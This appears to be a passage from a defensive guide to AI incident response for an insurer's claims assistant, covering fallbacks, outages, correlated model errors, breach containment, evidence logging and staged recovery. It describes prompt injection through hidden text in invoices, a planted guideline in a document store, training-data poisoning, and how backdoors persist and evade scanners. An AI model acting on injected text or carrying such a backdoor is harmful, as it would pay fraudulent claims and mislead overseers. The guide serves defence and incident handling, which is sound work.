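At some point the claims assistant will be unavailable because of an attack, a fault or a supplier's decision. The insurer will then need a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever failed. No single fallback is independent of every possible failure, so most plans need at least two.

### The choices

| Fallback | What speaks for it | What it costs | What defeats it |
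|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Ends the harm at once and needs no diagnosis | All work waits | An attack meant to stop the service |
| Remove the tools | The assistant still reads and summarises claims, but can't send money | Staff make every payment | Hidden text that distorts the summaries |
| Read-only access | Nobody can use the assistant to change records or plant notes in its memory | Staff enter every change by hand | Data theft, for which reading is enough |
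| Human approval | Nearly all the work continues | A few minutes per case, and approvers get tired | A forged document that also convinces the approver |
| Earlier version | Quick, and staff already know it | Recent improvements | Tampering older than that version, or an outage at the supplier |
| Fixed rules | Predictable, and can run on the insurer's own computers | Only simple cases qualify | Fraudsters who learn the rules, or a corrupted policy database |
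| Another supplier's model | Keeps most of the work automatic | A second contract and a second round of testing | Anything the two models share, such as documents or passwords |
| People | Need no AI and can handle unusual cases | Slow and expensive | Loss of the case files or network, or staff who are out of practice |

Human approval often takes less time than people expect. The claims assistant makes about 240 automatic payments a day, so one handler spending two minutes on each could approve them all in eight hours. The handler needs to see the original invoice, because someone who reads only the assistant's summary may approve the payment the hidden text was meant to trigger.

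The right restriction depends on how the system is built. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tightening input checks and content filters for a plain language model, resetting the memory of a system that keeps notes, quarantining the sources of one that retrieves documents, and disabling the tools of an agent. The claims assistant has all these parts, so it may need all these measures.

Restricting a system is much easier if its builders planned for it. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "bounded deployment" for a system with narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems and points where a person must approve an action. If its assistant is built this way, the insurer can remove the payment tool by changing one setting.

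### What the fallback shares with the system it replaces

A second model can't serve as a fallback if it uses the same compromised document store. If someone has planted a false repair guideline there, both models will read it and approve the same bad claims. Switching may make matters worse, because staff will assume it has solved the problem.

The insurer can check for this by going through the inventory in its contingency plan and marking each item that the fallback also uses. Each marked item is a single point of failure. For example, the backup model might come from a different company but use the same document store and the same key to the payment system. The insurer could give it a separate key and its own copy of the documents, and let only two members of staff change that copy. The copy will be a little out of date, but that is usually worth accepting.

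Thapa and colleagues warn that unconnected organisations can have the same weakness because they rely on the same models, software libraries or cloud companies. Two AI suppliers may rent computers in the same building without the insurer knowing, so the insurer should ask both where their models run.

### When suppliers fail

An earlier model from the same supplier is usually the cheapest fallback, and customers still had one when Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users, so it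 disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

Buying Fable 5 through another company didn't help, because Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms lost it at the same time, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). The outlet also reported that running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back". Switching models without notice is risky because the insurer may pay claims on the basis of a model it has never tested. The logs record the model version, so any change should set off an alert.

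Switching to an older Claude model would have been little help on 23 November 2026. For 78 minutes, requests to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models failed more often than usual, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, a tracker that quotes Anthropic's status page.

A second supplier protects against most such failures, but perhaps not all. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) attributes them to a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, which also affected companies that use the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for its staff and students, listed problems with both OpenAI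 and Claude that morning, so anyone there who kept one as a backup for the other may have lost both. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once, but the overlap is still a good reason to have one fallback that needs no outside model.

### Different suppliers, same mistakes

Even if a second model is available, it can make the same errors as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

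Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 maths problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true figure could be from 3% to 8%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together came to only about 2%, so comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for models that grade text. A panel of nine was worth about two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

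Models from different suppliers can make the same errors, likely because companies train them on much of the same text, which contains the same misconceptions. Some models also share an architecture. Flawed questions are another likely cause, and changing supplier won't fix those. Confidence scores may not reveal shared errors. In a test of only 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

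Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

share accepted by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 invalid insurance claims arrive and each model wrongly accepts 10% of them. If the errors were unrelated, 10 claims would get past both. In one set of measurements on 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. A correlation of 0.36 would let 42 invalid claims past both models. Using models from different families would reduce that to 33, so most of the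 overlap would remain.

The benefit was even smaller in practice, because error rates also differed from pair to pair. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. Under a second way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher for models from different families. An insurer choosing a backup should therefore consider its accuracy before its maker.

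Errors that both models make matter little in an outage, because the insurer already accepts roughly the same mistakes from the main model. They matter much more if the insurer switches because the main model was approving bad claims, or if it uses one model to check the other. The insurer can measure the overlap by running both models on past claims. Suppose that out of 500 claims, the main model is wrong on 30 and the backup on 40. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on the same two or three claims. If both are wrong on 15, the backup is right on only half of the claims the main model gets wrong. The test set should also include some invoices doctored with hidden text, because the same text may manipulate both models.

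### Who or what makes the switch

An automatic switch takes seconds but can react to a harmless change. A person can check the circumstances first, and may take an hour.

Both problems occurred in one outage on 23 July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). At 7:44am, maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to and from one region. Engineers began to move traffic elsewhere 65 minutes later, at 8:49. Moving it sooner might have shortened this disruption. Services had started to recover by 11:16, but then the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods activated in other regions and dropped traffic there, causing a second disruption. Services did not fully recover until 2:26pm.

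A simple calculation helps to decide which switches to automate. Switching is worthwhile when p is greater than F ÷ (F + L), where p is the probability that the alarm is real, F is the cost of switching for a false alarm, and L is the loss from failing to switch during a real incident. If disconnecting the payment tool for an hour costs €300 in extra work, and an hour's delay in a real attack costs €60,000, the insurer should disconnect it even if the alarm has only a 1 in 200 chance of being real. If moving all the work to people costs €40,000 and the possible loss is still €60,000, the insurer should switch only if the chance is more than 40%. The first switch should therefore be automatic, but someone should look at the evidence before making the second, within the time limit for the severity level.

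A monitor can also raise too many false alarms. One that takes a reading every five minutes takes about 105,000 a year. If 1% of normal readings look suspicious by chance, it will raise more than 1,000 false alarms a year, and staff will soon ignore it. Requiring two bad readings in a row cuts this to about ten a year, and requiring three cuts it to about one every ten years. But each extra reading delays the switch by five minutes, which costs €5,000 if an attacker is taking €1,000 a minute. False alarms will be more frequent if bad readings come in clusters, as they might after a hailstorm, so the insurer should test the rule on past data first.

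Switching back needs a stricter rule than switching away, or the system may keep alternating between two models. The insurer could wait for 30 minutes of normal readings after an ordinary outage, but after an attack, the contingency plan requires two people to approve the switch.

### When there are not enough people

The insurer can manage for a few days because its handlers can settle 250 of its 400 daily claims by hand, but larger operations can't. Suppose a national benefits office uses an AI system to process 12,000 cases a day, and a person needs six minutes for each. Handling every case by hand would take 1,200 hours a day, or 150 people working eight hours each. If breaks and meetings leave 85% of their time for cases, it would take about 177 people.

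If the office has 30 trained people, they can clear 2,400 cases a day at most. The other 9,600 join the backlog, and the plan has to say which fifth goes first. A sensible order is to start with people who would have no money for food or rent, then take cases with a legal deadline that week, and then the rest by date. Three problems can upset this order:

- **The AI system sets the priorities.** If it does, the order disappears along with the system. Staff need to be able to sort cases by something simple, such as a box on the form.
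- **More than a fifth of cases are urgent.** If a quarter are, 3,000 urgent cases arrive each day and 600 of them are left over every evening.
- **Ordinary cases never get a turn.** The office could reserve three of the 30 people for the oldest cases, which would clear 240 a day.

Fixed rules can slow the growth of the backlog. If 40% of cases are simple renewals that a rule can settle, the backlog grows by 4,800 a day instead of 9,600.

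The plan must also include a way for the office to catch up. After a three-day outage without rules, 28,800 cases are waiting, and 12,000 new ones arrive every day.

| Daily capacity of the restored AI system | People working on the backlog | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 cases | 30 | 12 days |
| 18,000 cases | None | 4.8 days |
| 18,000 cases | 30 | 3.4 days |

Spare computing capacity therefore matters more than the 30 people once the system is back. The office should arrange this capacity with its supplier in advance, since other customers may want to catch up at the same time. It also shouldn't expect to work at full speed on the first day after an attack, because staff will want to check more of the system's decisions.

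In a short outage, the best fallback may be to wait. If cases arrive evenly around the clock, a 78-minute outage like the one in November delays 650 cases. Processing them by hand would take 65 hours of work, whereas a system with spare capacity for 6,000 cases a day would catch up in less than three hours. Urgent cases should still go to people straight away.

### Do people lose the skill?

The estimate of six minutes per case may also be out of date. If staff have not done the work themselves for a year and now need eight minutes, 30 people would clear only 1,800 cases, and handling every case manually would take 200 people. Staff may also make more mistakes.

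The best-known evidence of skill loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which describes the study, found no other direct evidence of skill loss. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

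The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

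A later trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. But three of these seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

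The two results may be compatible, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI for other patients, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the first days of an outage would be the most dangerous, because staff have just lost a tool they use every day. Neither study measured those days separately or dealt directly with insurance claims or benefits.

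Regular practice is a reasonable precaution despite the weak evidence. If each of the 30 people works on cases without AI help for four hours a week, the office completes about 1,200 cases in 120 hours of staff time each week. It also gets an up-to-date figure for how long a case takes by hand and a set of human decisions to compare with the AI system's.

### Testing the fallback

Fallbacks also deteriorate for reasons other than lost skill. Passwords expire, trained staff leave, and rule tables still contain last year's rates. The only reliable way to find out whether a fallback still works is to switch to it on purpose. After its July outage, OpenAI promised more tests of this kind, including how its services perform when something they depend on fails.

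The benefits office could schedule its first test for a quiet Tuesday at 10:00. The organiser blocks the AI system's access to new cases, and 30 people work without it for four hours, counted from the first manual case. Real cases are better than invented ones because they reveal missing permissions and forms that nobody can find. The organiser ends the test early if urgent cases start missing their deadlines. To test a second model, the organiser should also cut off the main system's document store and keys to expose anything the two still share.

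| What the organiser measures | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the decision | 15 minutes or less |
| Time from the decision to the AI system's last action | 5 minutes or less, according to the logs |
| Time from the decision to the first case finished by hand | 60 minutes or less |
| Cases finished in the next four hours | At least 1,080 of the planned 1,200 |
| Urgent cases that miss their deadline | None |
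| Errors in a random sample of 200 finished cases | 16 or fewer |
| Cases lost or paid twice | None |
| Time to clear the backlog after switching back | 24 hours or less |

The limit of 16 errors assumes that staff normally get 5% of cases wrong, or an average of 10 in 200. With a limit of 10, staff working at their normal accuracy would fail about four tests in ten by chance. With a limit of 16, they will nearly always pass, and the test will detect a doubling of the error rate about four times in five. It will often miss smaller increases, which the office would need a larger sample to detect reliably.

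Two tests a year are a reasonable minimum, with another after any change of model, supplier or rules. One should take place at night or at a weekend. If the 30 people finish only 900 cases in four hours, each person is taking eight minutes per case. Until they get faster, the plan should assume that they will finish 1,800 cases a day and that the backlog will grow by 10,200 a day.

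## Containing a breach, keeping the evidence and restoring the system

While people or a second model carry on the work, responders have to stop the attack, find out what happened and make the assistant safe to use again. In the contingency plan's example, someone planted a false repair guideline in the claims assistant's document store on 1 June, and the insurer discovered it on 22 June. Suppose it is an instruction to accept invoices from one repair shop without comparing them with the photographs.

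### What to shut off in each type of system

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restrictions for each design. When applying them, responders need to know what to copy before deleting anything and what each step may miss.

| System | First steps | Copy before deleting anything | What the steps may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat model | Block the attacker's account, limit the number of requests and tighten the filters | Conversations and filter settings | The attacker returns with a new account and new wording |
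| Model with memory | Keep users' sessions apart and stop the assistant from reading or writing notes | The whole memory, with the date and origin of each note | Notes that have already spread to other systems |
| Model with a document store | Take the suspect source out of the search | The documents and the search index | Open conversations that already contain the text |
| Agent with tools | Disconnect the tools and cancel their credentials | Tool logs, working files and waiting jobs | Payments already in the queue |

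For a plain chat model, the coalition also suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. This makes the model more predictable, but it is a weak defence because an attack that already works most of the time may then work every time.

Responders can quarantine a document only if the system lets them isolate a single file. In the June case, the insurer should exclude the guideline and, until it knows more, everything else the same account uploaded.

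Responders need to cut an agent's access in the systems it connects to, as well as in its own settings. Removing the payment tool from the assistant's settings doesn't stop an intruder who has copied the key, so the insurer must also cancel the key in the payment system. A stop command that passes through the assistant is also unreliable. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges than the AI system, that keeps working when the system misbehaves.

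### Stopping the intruder or copying the evidence first

The coalition wants responders to make forensic copies before containment, including of the weights and the document store's search database. But under the insurer's plan, staff must not delay containment to save evidence. If an attacker is taking €1,000 a minute and a full copy takes 40 minutes, copying first costs €40,000.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because many containment steps destroy nothing. Disconnecting the payment tool takes seconds and leaves the logs, documents and memory as they were. Responders can decide by asking whether harm is continuing and whether the step would erase anything:

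- If the step erases nothing, take it at once.
- If it erases something and the harm has stopped, make the copy first.
- If it erases something and the harm continues, look for a gentler step that also stops the harm. If there is none, act and write down what was lost.

Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may include the intruder's programs and keys. Disconnecting it from the network usually stops the intruder just as well and preserves that evidence. Similarly, responders can stop the assistant from reading its notes without deleting them.

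The security team sometimes prefers to watch an intruder for a while to learn how far the break-in extends. This is defensible only if the intruder can no longer reach money or personal data, and someone senior should set a time limit. An intruder who notices the surveillance may start deleting files.

Whoever copies evidence should record the time, the source and the file's checksum, then store the copy where neither the assistant's credentials nor the ordinary administrators' accounts can change it. Otherwise nobody can show that the evidence is genuine.

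### What investigators need from the logs

The contingency plan already calls for logs of inputs, outputs, model versions, retrieved documents and tool calls, but an investigator needs more detail to reconstruct a decision.

| Record | Detail that is easy to forget |
|---|---|
| Full input | Uploaded files and earlier messages, as well as the customer's last question |
| Instructions | The exact text in force at that moment |
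| Model version | The precise release, since a general product name may cover several |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves or their checksums, because someone may have edited the file since |
| Tool calls | The values sent, the reply and any repeated attempts |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and the version of each filter |
| Raw output | The model's text before filters or other software changed it |
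| Time, user and case identifier | One clock and one identifier across all connected systems |

The coalition adds the logs of surrounding components, such as web servers and databases. These can show who uploaded the guideline, which the assistant's own logs can't show if the upload went through another program.

Investigators need the raw output because a model may answer differently when they run the same input again. Suppose the assistant approves a doctored invoice in one run out of 20 on average. An investigator who reruns it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no approval, and might wrongly clear the invoice. The investigator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval. With the original output on file, the investigator knows what the assistant did and can use reruns to study why.

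Text rarely takes up enough storage to justify discarding it. If each claim produces 50 kilobytes of text, 400 claims a day produce about 7 gigabytes a year. Photographs, at 15 megabytes per claim, would add 2.2 terabytes a year, but the insurer already keeps them in its claims files. The log needs only a checksum and a reference for each photograph, provided that nobody can overwrite the original.

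Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete log gathers customers' addresses, bank details and sometimes medical bills in one place, which makes it a target too. Software that removes names automatically helps, but it might also remove the hidden instruction that investigators are looking for. The insurer can instead encrypt the full text and require two people acting together to open it.

As with backup copies, the right retention period depends on how long breaches usually go unnoticed. With the 30-day limit suggested earlier, the insurer would find the June guideline after 21 days and have nine days left before the first relevant outputs were deleted. Suspending automatic deletion is therefore one of the first steps after any alarm.

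### Removing everything the intruder left behind

Deleting the false guideline may leave its effects in several places. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) lists where different attacks on agents persist, which makes it a good plan for finding what remains.

| Where the change persists | What responders do | How they check |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | End them all | No old session can continue |
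| Search index | Delete the document and rebuild the index from approved originals | A search for its distinctive sentences finds nothing |
| Memory | Restore a copy from before the breach, or start empty | No note dates from the affected period |
| Working files | Rebuild the computer | Its files match an approved list |
| Access tokens | Cancel them at the service that issued them | An attempt to use the old token fails |
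| Connected agents | Trace what the compromised agent sent them | None acts on a message from the affected period |
| Update channel | Stop automatic updates and compare components with the publisher's originals | The checksums match |

Responders should cancel stolen credentials during containment but create new ones only after they have closed the intruder's way in, and should do so from a clean computer. Otherwise, the intruder may read the new credentials. Responders should also search instructions, documents and logs for keys that someone pasted there.

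Rebuilding a compromised computer from a trusted copy is safer than cleaning it, because cleaning removes only what the responders find. Model files need the same caution. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in model files, which can run as soon as a computer loads them, from harmful behaviour that the model has learned. Malware scanners look for hidden malware, but they can't find learned behaviour, because it is spread through the weights and contains no malicious program. Investigators should open suspect model files only on an isolated machine.

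Staff can then use the logs to find which customers the guideline affected. About 8,400 claims arrived between 1 and 22 June. If the assistant retrieved the guideline for 130 of them, staff can start with those. Without a record of retrieved documents, they would have to consider all 8,400.

Responders also have to find out whether any model was trained on the planted material. To do this, they need a record of the checkpoint each model version started from and the exact data used to train it. Suppose the insurer exported its claims on 10 June and used them to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). That version and every later version built on it are suspect. The coalition recommends tracking whether users' inputs enter future training data, since a customer's upload could otherwise change a model's weights without anyone noticing.

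Investigators should also suspect models trained on a tainted model's outputs, even if those outputs look harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) passed a habit of answering in German from one model to another through lists of numbers that contained no German words. The transfer they studied depends on both models starting from the same weights, which is common when a company builds several versions from one base model.

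### When someone has stolen the weights

None of this recovers stolen weights. Thieves can remove the model's safeguards and attack it for as long as they like without appearing in anyone's logs. Gekker and colleagues report that experts gave high priority to deterring theft by governments and to storing weights in tamper-resistant hardware, both of which have to be in place before a theft.

Several useful steps remain:

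- **Find out what else went.** The filters, instructions and training data may have been in the same place. With those, thieves can imitate the whole system.
- **Treat the weights as a possible leak of personal data.** Models memorise parts of their training data, so a model fine-tuned on insurance claims may reproduce customers' details.
- **Make the copy less useful for attacks.** The owner can move its own service to a different model sooner than planned, and test its filters against attacks developed on the stolen version.
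- **Look for the copy in use.** Some owners train in a fingerprint, a secret phrase that produces a recognisable answer. It can support a request to take down a public copy, but thieves who keep the model private won't expose it to the test.
- **Warn others.** Customers and companies that run the same model may face the same attacks.

Replacing the model in the owner's service doesn't disable the stolen copy, but it may make attacks rehearsed on that copy less effective against the new model.

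### How little poison it takes

A poisoned model can be harder to recognise than a stolen one because it may behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to add to a model's training text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest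 models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The same 250 documents may not be enough to teach every model every behaviour. Gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents of up to 4 billion weights and found that a harmful hidden behaviour survived clean later training. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. The main experiments used a much larger dose, 0.1% of the training text, though some effect remained at far lower doses.

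An insurer that fine-tunes its own model can inspect its training data more easily if the dataset is small. If 250 of 20,000 past claims are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has an 8% chance of missing them all. If the same 250 are among 2 million, the chance is about 98%. Even in the smaller set, the person checking the sample has to recognise a poisoned claim.

### Can anyone find the hidden behaviour?

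Backdoor detection has improved in 2026, but no method can certify that a model is clean. Microsoft's scanner relies on three observations about backdoored models: they tend to reproduce fragments of the data that poisoned them, their internal attention patterns change when the trigger appears, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner therefore collects text the model has memorised and ranks the phrases that could be triggers. It needs the model files, so customers with access only to a hosted model can't use it.

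*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour varies from one answer to the next. Microsoft itself advises using it as one of several defences.

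The scanner's first step, letting the model generate text freely and looking for traces of the poisoning, worked poorly in another paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Only one of 512 outputs related to the hidden behaviour, a strong tendency to bring up Harry Potter. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with another model, did make that output stand out.

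Investigators may also be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the model's weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The method failed on models built to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

A positive scan is a good reason to withdraw a model at once, but a negative scan is much weaker evidence, especially if the attacker could have tried the same scanner beforehand. The record of where the model and its data came from should count for more than a negative scan.

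### Repairing a poisoned model

| Repair | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Removes everything the model learned after a chosen version | Useless if that version is already poisoned |
| Filtering inputs | Keeps a known trigger away from the model | Variants of the trigger may get through |
| Filtering training data | Protects the next version | Leaves the present model unchanged |
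| Further training | Sometimes weakens or removes the behaviour | Unreliable, and hard to verify |
| Full retraining | Removes the effect of all the poison that staff have taken out | Expensive, and any poison they missed goes back in |

Rollback is usually the best first step because it is quick and uses a version the insurer has already tested. But to choose a safe version, the insurer needs to know when the training data was poisoned. If the poisoned data was added on 1 June, a version trained in May is a good candidate. If nobody knows when the attack began, an older version may be poisoned too.

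An input filter can buy time. However, because approximate triggers often work, blocking one exact phrase isn't enough.

Results conflict on whether further training on clean data disables a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier stage of training. But Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that a short run of clean training had no effect on theirs. The studies used different backdoors, models and amounts of training, so none supports a general rule that clean training works.

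Bouger and colleagues had more success when they trained models to ignore one known trigger, which also suppressed some backdoors they hadn't targeted. For instance, removing a backdoor that switched the model's output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. They suggest that defenders could plant a harmless backdoor and later remove it, which might also remove unknown ones. The idea is interesting for research, but it isn't reliable enough to justify reopening a payment system.

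Adding clean examples to poisoned training data can even strengthen the poison's effect. In the experiment with number lists, Clarke and colleagues marked 5,000 lists from the German-speaking model with the user name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists with other names or none, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The clean examples probably helped the model learn to associate the name with the behaviour, because the name no longer appeared in every example.

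This finding concerns clean and poisoned data in the same training run, so it doesn't contradict the studies in which clean training came afterwards. But it means that testing a suspicious dataset on its own can give false reassurance, so the insurer should test the complete mixture it intends to use.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than a real responder would have, but none worked against all the attacks. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, however, one method removed a particular backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated data identified.

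Full retraining removes the poison's influence completely if staff have found every poisoned example, but they may not find them all. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* also describes experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining failed to remove the harm even after the researchers had found and deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) similarly warn in *Potion* that poison left in the data restores the trigger.

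The insurer can reduce this risk by discarding all data from the compromised source and period, including examples that look harmless. It loses some good data but no longer has to recognise each bad example.

Retraining also takes much less computing if the poison entered during fine-tuning, because the insurer can return to the clean checkpoint it started from and fine-tune again on cleaned data. *RapidUn* (2025) uses this procedure as its strong but compute-intensive standard for judging faster repairs. If the poison was in the supplier's original training data, only the supplier can retrain, and the insurer's realistic choice is to switch to a different model. Either way, the insurer has a new model, which needs the full set of tests.

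### Hashes, signatures and component lists

A rollback is safe only if the stored version is the one that passed the tests. The checksum should be a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. Staff calculate the hash when they approve a checkpoint and again when the serving computer loads it. They should store the approved hash separately from the checkpoint, because an intruder who can replace both will pass the check.

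A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The insurer can sign its own checkpoints after testing and include the test results, training data version and settings in the signed record. Instructions, filters and fine-tuning files need hashes too, since changing any of them can affect the assistant's behavior.

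The component inventory connects these records. The G7 working group's proposal, which the AI Safety Institute summarises, includes models, training, datasets, security features, performance measures, licences and infrastructure in the inventory. Hashes and signatures protect both the components and the inventory.

| Check | What it establishes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the approved one | Whether the approved file was safe, or whether someone copied it |
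| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether that person tested it well, or whether a thief used the key |
| Component inventory | Which parts the system contains and where they came from | How they behave together, or whether an unlisted part exists |

A model poisoned during training and then signed by its honest developer passes all three checks. For a hosted model, the insurer usually can't calculate a hash, so it has to rely on the supplier's version name and rerun a fixed set of test claims to look for unexpected changes.

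### Checklist for the return to service

The coalition recommends a gradual return, with approval from leadership at key points. Before the assistant sees any live claims, the insurer should be able to confirm each of these points in writing:

1. Security staff have closed the way in. If they haven't found it, they have named the restriction that will stay in place until they do.
2. Investigators have copied the evidence, and the lawyers have confirmed that repairs may begin under the reporting rules.
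3. Every credential is new, and the old ones no longer work.
4. The hashes of the weights, instructions, filters and software match the approved versions on the computer that will run them.
5. The document store and memory contain nothing planted or derived from planted material.
6. The training record shows no tainted data, or the insurer has replaced the model.
7. Test scores match those from before the breach, apart from differences that chance can explain.
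8. The original attack and reworded versions of it fail. Someone who didn't carry out the repair runs this test.
9. The stop switch works, and the fallback still has enough staff.

The assistant can then return in stages. The figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Minimum time | Condition for moving on | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | Processes old claims and doctored documents | Half a day | No wrong approval in 300 runs of each doctored document | Head of security |
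| Parallel work | Reads live claims while handlers decide without seeing its answers | 1 day | Staff can explain every serious disagreement | Head of claims |
| Human approval | Proposes payments, and a handler checks each against the original invoice | 1 day | No sign of the attack | Heads of claims and security |
| Limited payments | Pays up to €300 per claim and 20 claims an hour | 7 days | No orange or red alert | Heads of claims and security |
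| Normal limits | Pays up to €1,000 per claim and 40 claims an hour | 30 days of closer monitoring | No unexplained change | Heads of claims and security |

The 300 runs guard against missing an attack that works only occasionally. If a document were still approved 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no approvals in 300 runs would be only 5%.

The first three stages take two and a half days, so the insurer would have half a day to finish the investigation and repairs if it is to restore automatic payments within its three-day objective. That is unlikely to be enough after a three-week breach, and the insurer should miss the objective rather than skip a stage. Most claims can move again once handlers are approving the assistant's proposals, so most customers won't have to wait for the whole process.

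During the 30 days of closer monitoring, handlers could recheck a random tenth of automatic payments, about 24 a day. The security team should rerun the doctored documents every day and set an alarm for any attempt to use a cancelled credential, because such an attempt would suggest the intruder is still trying to get in. After an orange alert, the assistant goes back to the human approval stage.

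## How two companies responded to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

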